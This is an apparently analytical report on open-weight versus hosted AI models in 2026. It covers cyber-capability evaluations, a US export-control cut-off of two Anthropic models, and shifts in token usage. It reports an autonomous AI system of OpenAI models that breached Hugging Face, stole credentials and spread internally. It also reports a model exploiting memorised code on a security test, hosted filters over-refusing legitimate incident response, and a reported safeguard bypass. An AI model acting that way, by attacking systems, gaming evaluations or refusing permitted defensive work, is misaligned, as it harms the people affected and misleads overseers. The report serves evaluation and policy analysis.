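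In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI warns that its cyber ranges give weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because there are fewer ranges, and that a model may stall on a range because of poor long-term planning as well as poor hacking skills. AISI did not make a special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also says that the study supports no inferences about capabilities other than cyber, and it does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

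The shorter lag did not necessarily mean that open-weight models were closer in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's estimates of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that frontier models complete with 80% reliability was growing. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. An eight-month lag at the older rate means that closed models can handle tasks twice as long as open-weight models can, while a 5.5-month lag at the newer rate means tasks about 2.25 times as long. This rough calculation uses the middle of each of AISI's ranges, but it suggests that faster progress at the frontier could have offset the shorter lag.

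The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40% of a set of hacking exercises called Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 74%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. CAISI later judged Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, to be only a modest improvement on V3.1.

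GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model from Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which is consistent with the four-month lag AISI found on narrow tasks. The lag was longer in general ability, where GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of the model's cyber capabilities and updated it on 12 August.

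The institutes used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test built on 41 recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches across all the tasks. The most serious milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The institutes also ran "The Last Ones", with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

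| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The Decoder reports that the closed models scored 76.2% on ExploitBench. K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model for cyber work. It narrowed the gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models by about a third on the simulated network and by less than a sixth on ExploitBench.

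UK AISI / CAISI concluded from the one complete run that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the same simulation. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the tests.

The assessment has several limitations:

- The way Moonshot hosted K3 meant that the institutes could run only a selection of their cyber tests.
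- K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the scores of other models.
- The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards of the American models to measure their full ability. The public versions have these safeguards on.
- "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a deliberate route for the attack.

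Ten runs are also a small sample, so one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Small differences in score deserve similar caution, since CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench earlier in the same month.

### GLM-5.3 and the autumn estimates

K3 did not achieve code execution, but another open-weight model soon did. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic then tested it on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview. These figures need independent support because Anthropic sells competing models and was warning about this release.

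Mythos Preview dates from April, so a comparison with it does not show that GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the scenarios were not identical.

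Other groups have estimated the cyber lag in months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 tasks and ten human experts. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on an Epoch index of cyber capability. The Straits Times reports an estimate by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI.

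| Estimate | Open-weight models | Lag in cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Releases of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| NIST, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

NIST's and Epoch's estimates of the gap differ by two or three months for the same model. AISI found that the gap narrowed by as much between 2025 and July 2026, so comparing estimates from different groups cannot show whether it has narrowed since 2025. AISI's comparison over time is better evidence because the tests came from one organisation.

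### What distorts the measurements

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks without making it equally good at other work. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and suggests this may be because their developers tune more aggressively for public ones. It therefore thinks its own estimate may understate the gap.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. Zhipu described the model's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI says GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on a CAISI test that could not have been in the model's training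 data. In mathematics, CAISI had to use a prompt supplied by Zhipu because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

A model can also score well on a security test by remembering code instead of analysing it. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. But Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memory makes both kinds of model look better at finding flaws and may not change the gap between them.

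Testing closed models with their safeguards off measures what they can do for their developer or a vetted customer, which may be much more than they will do for everyone else. An ordinary customer who asks Claude Fable for high-risk cyber help gets an answer from an older model. By contrast, when CAISI ran ten ExploitBench tasks with each model's normal safeguards on, GLM-5.2 never refused. For someone without special access, an open-weight model that is months behind in the tests can be the better tool for high-risk cyber work.

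Comparisons that leave out unreleased models make the true frontier look closer than it is. Epoch's index includes only models with enough public results, and Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An ordinary customer cannot use unreleased models, so they add nothing to the value of a subscription. But a government that wants to know how far its rivals' best systems are ahead of public weights needs to count them.

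Results also depend on how much computing a model uses. In Lyptus's study, giving GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million raised the length of the tasks it could complete from 3.1 hours of human work to 10.5. AISI gave open and closed models the same number of tokens, but the price of those tokens varied widely. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one run of "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 71 V4-Pro runs.

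Extra attempts help most when a model sometimes succeeds. If Kimi K3 has a one-in-ten chance of completing the simulated attack and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success. Extra attempts help much less if the model gets stuck at the same point every time. Outside a simulation, failed attempts might also alert the defenders.

Most of these scores describe the largest open-weight models, which many users cannot run themselves. In Mozilla's September figures, the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's main index. The best open model that fits on a single server was about 10 points behind the top, and the best that fits on a single accelerator was about 23 points behind, as Tom's Hardware reports. Users can avoid that loss by sending requests to a third-party host, unless they must keep everything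 on one small machine.

### Why the gap varies by task

CAISI's method for combining test results helps explain why the same gap can be large for one job and negligible for another. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales ability so that a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving any task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points stronger has a 91% chance (odds of 10 to 1).

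| Difficulty for the weaker model | Weaker model succeeds | Model 400 points stronger succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 99.9% |
| Moderate | 50% | 91% |
| Hard | 24% | 76% |
| Very hard | 1% | 9% |

With this advantage, the stronger model makes the greatest difference on tasks that the weaker one completes about a quarter of the time, where it adds 52 percentage points. On easy tasks there is little left to gain. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern:

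| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model tested | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% | 1.4 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 |
| Fixing software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% | 14.3 |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 31.2 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% | 35.8 |
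| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be mostly measurement error. The closed model would offer almost no benefit to a user who needs help with school mathematics, but it could greatly help a software company move an old program to a new language.

Small differences in reliability also compound in long tasks. If an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and any failure ends it, a model that succeeds at 93.1% of steps finishes about one attack in ten, while one that succeeds at 98.7% finishes about two in three. Those are close to the completion rates of K3 and the best closed models in "The Last Ones", although the real steps vary in difficulty. In translation, the same difference in accuracy per sentence would mean more corrections for an editor, but the rest of the document would still be usable.

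How far downloadable models lag depends on the task, even within programming. Kimi K3 reached first place on a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena within hours of its launch, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Days later, the British and American institutes reported that it had not achieved code execution on any ExploitBench task. A web developer could reasonably have preferred K3 to every closed model that week, but a team that tests browsers for serious flaws would have had good reason to pay for a closed model.

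For some harmful uses, whether an open-weight model can do the job matters more than how far it lags behind hosted models. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 reached the level of capability that had caused alarm about Mythos Preview. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

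## How cut-offs, refusals and monitoring push users away from a host

A team that needs the strongest model must still be able to access it and get answers from it. In June 2026, customers of Anthropic's two best models lost access to both within hours because of a US government order. A month later, Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models, was investigating a break-in when hosted models refused to help it read the attacker's logs.

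### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. A week earlier, an executive order had created a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable before its launch, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying that it could not block only foreigners at short notice. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Companies using the two models through large cloud platforms lost access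 at the same time. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that a second cloud supplier was no protection because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, not on the platforms.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but it did not mention Fable. Anthropic said the approved group consisted of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Mythos came back for a limited group on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with extra filters against attempts to bypass its safeguards. The public had been without Fable for about 19 days.

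The reason for the order is disputed, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two main accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a serious bypass of Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

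Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other theories: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that the order continued a quarrel over limits Anthropic had placed on military use. Tech Policy Press also notes a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

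The chance of another cut-off depends on which account is right. If the problem was a weakness in Fable's safeguards, stronger filters would make a repeat less likely. If it was a feud between one company and the administration, filters would not help, but a customer would be safer with another American developer. If the government was worried about foreign access as such, a foreign customer would be at risk with any American developer.

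OpenAI also accepted restrictions on its new model, GPT-5.6. Dawn reports that it agreed to let the government approve every customer. The launch announcement quoted by Mayer Brown describes a milder, short-term step, a release at the government's request to a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". On either account, a foreign firm that wanted the model in its first weeks needed the US government's goodwill as well as OpenAI's.

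### A new use of export law, without published criteria

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. But it had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

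Export controls are hard to apply to a hosted model because it never leaves the host's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether someone who sends a prompt and receives a reply has received an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code, and the department said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

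The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can distil a hosted model by sending it enough requests, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an answer containing attack code might itself be controlled technology. However, the letter covered the models as a whole, not just dangerous answers.

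The letter's worldwide scope is harder to defend. It applied to foreigners from every country, although one of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. By then the models had been off for 11 days, and Fable returned eight days later. Even a customer with a strong case can therefore go without the service while waiting for a court to rule.

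Customers also could not have seen the order coming. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that, ten days earlier, the White House had chosen voluntary reviews and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had published no standard that Fable had failed to meet. The government made no exception for allies at first, and Rozenshtein reports that it had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities. A customer could not tell from a model's abilities, or from its review by two governments, whether it was at risk of restriction. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish the technical features that concern it. That would at least show customers which models the government might restrict.

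### The reaction abroad

Criticism in Europe crossed party lines, although much of it came from politicians outside government. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and presidential candidate, as saying that a nation that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British companies were testing. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands also called for AI sovereignty.

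President Emmanuel Macron also warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, but the German Marshall Fund describes allied governments' reaction as mixed. It reports that within a week more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

On 13 June, Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run regardless of borders. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free of export-control risk. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats all three announcements as responses to the directive. The advertising may have been a response, but training a model takes time, so Zhipu and Rio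 must already have had theirs nearly ready. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models to keep control of their own fate.

### Why using a chokepoint drives people away from it

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in 2019 how a state at the hub of a global network can coerce those who depend on it. It can cut them off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through the network (the "panopticon effect"). Their examples were financial messaging and internet infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the clouds that serve them. They argue that coercion gives its targets a reason to leave, and that repeated coercion makes them leave faster.

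A firm that has never seen a government withdraw a model may treat the risk as zero and spend nothing on alternatives. After it happens once, the firm sees some chance of another cut-off, and a fallback becomes worth paying for. This applies even to firms that never used Fable, since they also learned that American suppliers' models can be withdrawn. Each firm that prepares a fallback has less to lose from the next cut-off, so the government has less leverage over it.

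Leaving an AI host is easier than leaving a financial network. A bank that quits the main messaging system loses contact with the banks that stay, so it needs many others to leave with it. A company can move its log analysis from Fable to GLM-5.2 on its own, and it may save money by doing so. Gordon (2026) reported just after the cut-off that Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, about 14 times the $3.48 that DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro.

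But users who leave a host get a weaker model. Froman says that people outside the United States must choose between models they could lose at any time and open models, mostly Chinese, that are slightly behind and carry their own risks. The threat of a cut-off therefore puts the most pressure on users who need capabilities developed in the last few months.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. A hosted model has one, because a known company controls the servers. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours.

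### What GPS and Galileo suggest

Woodward and Rogoyski's comparison with GPS supports part of this argument. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though the United States had stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 and kept only the ability to deny the service. This suggests that a host can lose its customers' confidence without cutting anyone off, and that customers still have reason to prepare for losing a service after it is restored.

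Galileo is weaker evidence that users will abandon the original service, because Europeans kept using GPS after Galileo began offering initial services in 2016. Many phones now combine signals from both systems. Similarly, an AI customer might rent Fable and keep an open-weight model in reserve. European governments built Galileo partly because they feared losing access to GPS, but they also wanted work for their own space industries.

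Europe had to design and launch satellites before it had any alternative to GPS, while a company can download a usable model in a day. Keeping an AI alternative close to the frontier is harder, because a navigation system can stay accurate for years but a leading model falls behind within months. The comparison with GPS therefore suggests that many users will quickly obtain a second-best model, and that few states will try to match the best one.

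Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of continued access are even less credible in AI than they were for GPS. The United States government ran GPS itself, but frontier AI is supplied by private firms, which have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

### When safeguards block defenders

A host can also lose users while its service is running normally, if its safeguards stop them from doing legitimate work. The clearest case is Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in in July 2026. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate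 real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face staff first sent the log to frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because it contained real attack commands and exploit code. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. It says such an analysis would usually take days.

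Hugging Face's account is first-hand and specific about why the hosted models failed. It does not compare the quality of GLM-5.2's work with what the hosted models could have done without their filters. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in showing that they are useful, but its conclusion is modest. It says the episode is no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advises defenders to find and vet, before an emergency, a capable model they can run themselves.

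Hugging Face also complained that its own investigators were blocked while no usage policy had restrained the attacker. It did not yet know which model had attacked it. OpenAI then disclosed that the attacker was a group of OpenAI's own models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test. The attacker had therefore not bypassed the filters on a public service. The case shows that filters can hinder a defender in an emergency, but it is poor evidence of how well they stop criminals.

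Filters make this mistake because a line of attack code looks the same whether a criminal or an investigator sends it. Suppose a host receives 10,000 requests containing attack code, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that stops 95% of the attackers' requests and 20% of the rest will block 95 malicious requests and 1,980 legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but when attackers are a small minority, even a fairly good filter blocks more legitimate requests than malicious ones. A looser filter would block fewer legitimate requests but let more attacks through.

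The host can do better if it knows who is asking, which is the purpose of Anthropic's vetted access to Mythos. But vetting takes time, so it helps only organisations that apply before they need access.

Even without an emergency, refusals reduce what customers get for their money. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many Fable users found its safeguards too broad. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Anthropic notified users when a flagged Fable request was switched to the older Opus 4.8, except when the filters detected possible distillation. AI researchers objected, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too. A hidden switch can do more damage than an open refusal, because customers who don't know they got a weaker answer have no reason to try another model.

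The measures that ended the cut-off may have made refusals more common. Anthropic brought Fable back on 1 July with additional filters, and about two weeks later its safeguards refused requests from Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that the new filters caused those refusals, and Anthropic has since loosened its safeguards, most recently in Fable 5.2. But a host that filters more strictly to satisfy a worried government will probably also block more of its legitimate customers.

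Supporters of open weights soon made defenders' needs a political argument. On 24 July, a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face argued in a joint statement that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Several signatories publish open-weight models or sell the hardware that runs them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were raising concerns in Washington that same week about Chinese open-weight models.

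### What the host can see

To filter requests and investigate misuse, a host has to read and store at least some of what its customers send. Anthropic admitted that its 30-day retention of customer data, which also applied to Fable 5, had "real costs for us with customers".

Hugging Face saw keeping its data in-house as a second benefit of using GLM-5.2. The attacker's log referred to stolen credentials, and using GLM-5.2 meant that the company didn't have to send them outside its own systems. An organisation with a similar log might avoid a host just to keep the data private, even if the host's filters let every request through. Foreign governments also worry that a host's own government could demand to see what they send to the host. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect.

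### Reasons to keep renting

The June cut-off lasted less than three weeks, and a company that lost Fable could still use Opus 4.8, so for most work it lost only the difference between the two models. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, although Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had already built the affected models into their operations and had to stop in the middle of tasks.

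Still, nobody knew on 13 June how long the interruption would last. A hospital or a cyber agency has to plan for an outage that could last longer than 19 days. For this reason, Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the loss of trust to outlast the ban, though they made this prediction on the day Fable returned.

Most users also face little risk of a government cut-off, because the June order spared the older models that are good enough for routine work. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them and their government a commercial reason to keep the service running, but this did not prevent the order. The risk is also greatest for the models that a hosted-access regime would exist to provide, because their dangerous capabilities make a government want to restrict them.

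Open-weight models also create dependencies. A government cannot delete copies that people already hold, but it can forbid companies under its authority to use them, or make using them uncomfortable, so James Lewis of CEPA is only partly right that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model. In April 2026, two US House committees wrote to Airbnb to ask about its use of Chinese models, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Reports in July suggested that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if Washington imposed them and pressed its allies to do the same, American decisions could affect both an allied state's hosted models and its fallback.

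The hardware that runs a downloaded model may also come from the country the user wants to depend on less. A state that moves from an American model to a Chinese one, for example, may still need American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes in which about 70% of projects had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

The supply of new open models is also uncertain. China could decide to keep its developers' strongest models closed, particularly if someone used an open one to attack Chinese targets. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as capable as Mythos are considered risky, China will not want them to be open either. A company that has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep using it but has no guarantee that Zhipu will publish the next version.

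## Who uses downloadable models and who still rents

By August 2026, Chinese models, most of them open-weight, were processing about twice as many tokens as American ones on the OpenRouter marketplace. Closed developers still earned most of the money, and their revenue kept growing. Most of the shift on OpenRouter seems to have happened before 12 June, when a US government order took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Nearly all measured open-weight use is also rented, because models run on users' own machines leave no public record.

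### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | How often people or their software fetch a model from a site such as Hugging Face | Whether anyone runs the model, and copies passed on elsewhere |
| Derived models | Modified versions that people publish | Versions that companies keep private, and whether anyone uses the published ones |
| Marketplace tokens | Text processed through one intermediary | Use on private machines or through a direct contract with a developer |
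| Revenue and spending | What customers pay | Free downloads, and the amount of work done at low prices |
| Government projects | Choices that states or state-backed bodies announce | How many people use the result |

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that Chinese developers narrowly led American ones in Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, with 17.1% of the total against 15.8%. About two-thirds of downloads were of models from everyone else. Downloads also don't measure how much a model is used, since a company that serves a million customers with a model may have downloaded it only once.

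The Chinese lead was much larger in derived models. In September 2025, 63% of new derived models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese models. More permissive licences may have helped. In 2024 Alibaba restricted two sizes of its Qwen2.5 model to research, but the next year it released Qwen3 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

Models derived from open-weight ones are the best public evidence that people have their own copies of the weights, since someone who modifies a model usually has a copy. However, a count of derived models doesn't distinguish small models that run on a laptop from those that need a server, and only the largest open-weight models come close to hosted models in ability.

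More recent download figures are less informative. A 2026 People's Daily headline puts cumulative downloads of Chinese models above 10 billion, but a cumulative total can only rise, and it does not show Chinese models' share of all downloads.

### Peaks and averages on OpenRouter

*State of AI*, by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that Chinese open models averaged about 13% of OpenRouter's tokens over the year to November 2025. Their share started as low as 1.2% and reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Open models from other countries averaged 13.7%, and closed models from outside China averaged 70%.

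The study gives a second figure of about 30% for all open models together and calls it an equilibrium, but that equilibrium did not last. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models alone had more than 30% of traffic in every week from 8 February 2026, and sometimes 46%.

Other figures for 2026 are higher because they leave some traffic out. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) dates from February, so its 61% and The Decoder's maximum of 46% are very unlikely to be shares of the same total. Tunguz's 69.1% share for open-weight models covers only tokens sent to models that OpenRouter names in its charts. It leaves out the smaller models that OpenRouter groups as "Others", which raises the share of every model that remains.

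OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. It was handling just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenAI's developer service had recently averaged 8.6 trillion a day, according to the *State of AI* announcement. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, compares OpenRouter's later volume of about 3 trillion tokens a day with 140 trillion in China.

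Developers use OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy, so its traffic probably shifts between models faster than the rest of the market does. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) warns that tokens don't measure users, requests or spending. A wordy model ranks higher than a concise one because it uses more tokens for the same job.

### Whether the June cut-off moved users

Dawn linked growing interest in open models to the American restrictions of June 2026. It reported that the combined OpenRouter share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. If the restrictions caused much of that fall, most of it should have come after 12 June.

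Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) gives average shares for the four weeks to mid-April of 13.3% for Google, 12.3% for Anthropic and 9.8% for OpenAI, or 35.4% together. If Dawn and Codesota measured shares in the same way, about 20 of the 22 percentage points had already been lost two months before the order.

The April figure makes the three American companies look weaker than they were, because the Chinese company Xiaomi offered one of its models free from 18 March to 2 April. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) excludes that model for those days. Codesota puts Xiaomi's share at 13% of tokens over the four weeks. Removing all of Xiaomi's tokens, free and paid, would raise the three companies' share to about 41%, which would still mean they had lost 14 of the 22 points by mid-April.

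Dirac, which makes software for programmers, tracks the ten largest developers on OpenRouter. It found that closed models led 60 to 40 in March, but open models led by the same margin in mid-June. The order was only a few days old by then, so it can't have contributed much to the reversal.

Vercel, an American cloud company, runs another service that passes requests from applications to models. Vercel's monthly reports include *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), which covers June, and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), which covers July. The May figure below comes from *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend*, Plushcap's summary of an earlier monthly report.

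| 2026 | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter | DeepSeek on Vercel | Four Chinese open-weight developers on Vercel |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55% | – | – |
| April | 35% | Under 1% | 11% |
| May | – | 17% | – |
| June | 33% | 22.6% | 29% |
| July | – | About 25% | 36% |

DeepSeek gained at least 16 points on Vercel between April and May, before the cut-off on 12 June. It gained about six in June and two or three in July. If users had rushed away from American models after the cut-off, the June gain should have been larger than the previous one.

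The open-weight share on Vercel does not appear to have jumped during the Fable cut-off. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) puts it at 28.4% on 24 June, in the middle of the cut-off and 12 days after it began. The average for the whole month was 29%, though the two figures may not count exactly the same models.

### New releases and prices

Much of the shift is due to new models. DeepSeek's rise in May followed the launch of its V4 models, and Tunguz found that token use on OpenRouter had repeatedly surged since 2025 after launches of open-weight models.

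GLM-5.2's growth is harder to interpret, because Zhipu released the model the day after Fable went offline. Its daily volume on Vercel grew about fiftyfold between 16 June and the end of the month, and some of that growth may have come from customers looking for a replacement for Fable. But a strong new model can also grow quickly while Fable is available. Moonshot's Kimi K3 tripled its daily volume between its launch week and the last week of July, after Fable had returned. GLM-5.2's growth figure is also large partly because the model started from almost nothing.

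American models were also becoming more expensive. On Vercel the average price paid per token rose by almost 20% in May, and the price of leading closed models rose by about 12% in June. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, links the gap between Chinese and American models to a shift by several American companies away from flat-rate subscriptions. The Decoder quotes an OpenRouter employee who says Chinese open models save users 60% to 90%. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions.

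Price later brought some traffic back to a closed model. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80%, making it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, according to *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). In OpenRouter's figures to 15 September, Luna ranked first with 17.4 trillion tokens, ahead of Tencent's Hy4 preview with 13.6 trillion. Luna was fairly new, so the discount may not explain all of this usage. Still, its customers chose an American closed model three months after the US government had shown that it could withdraw one.

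### What happened when Fable returned

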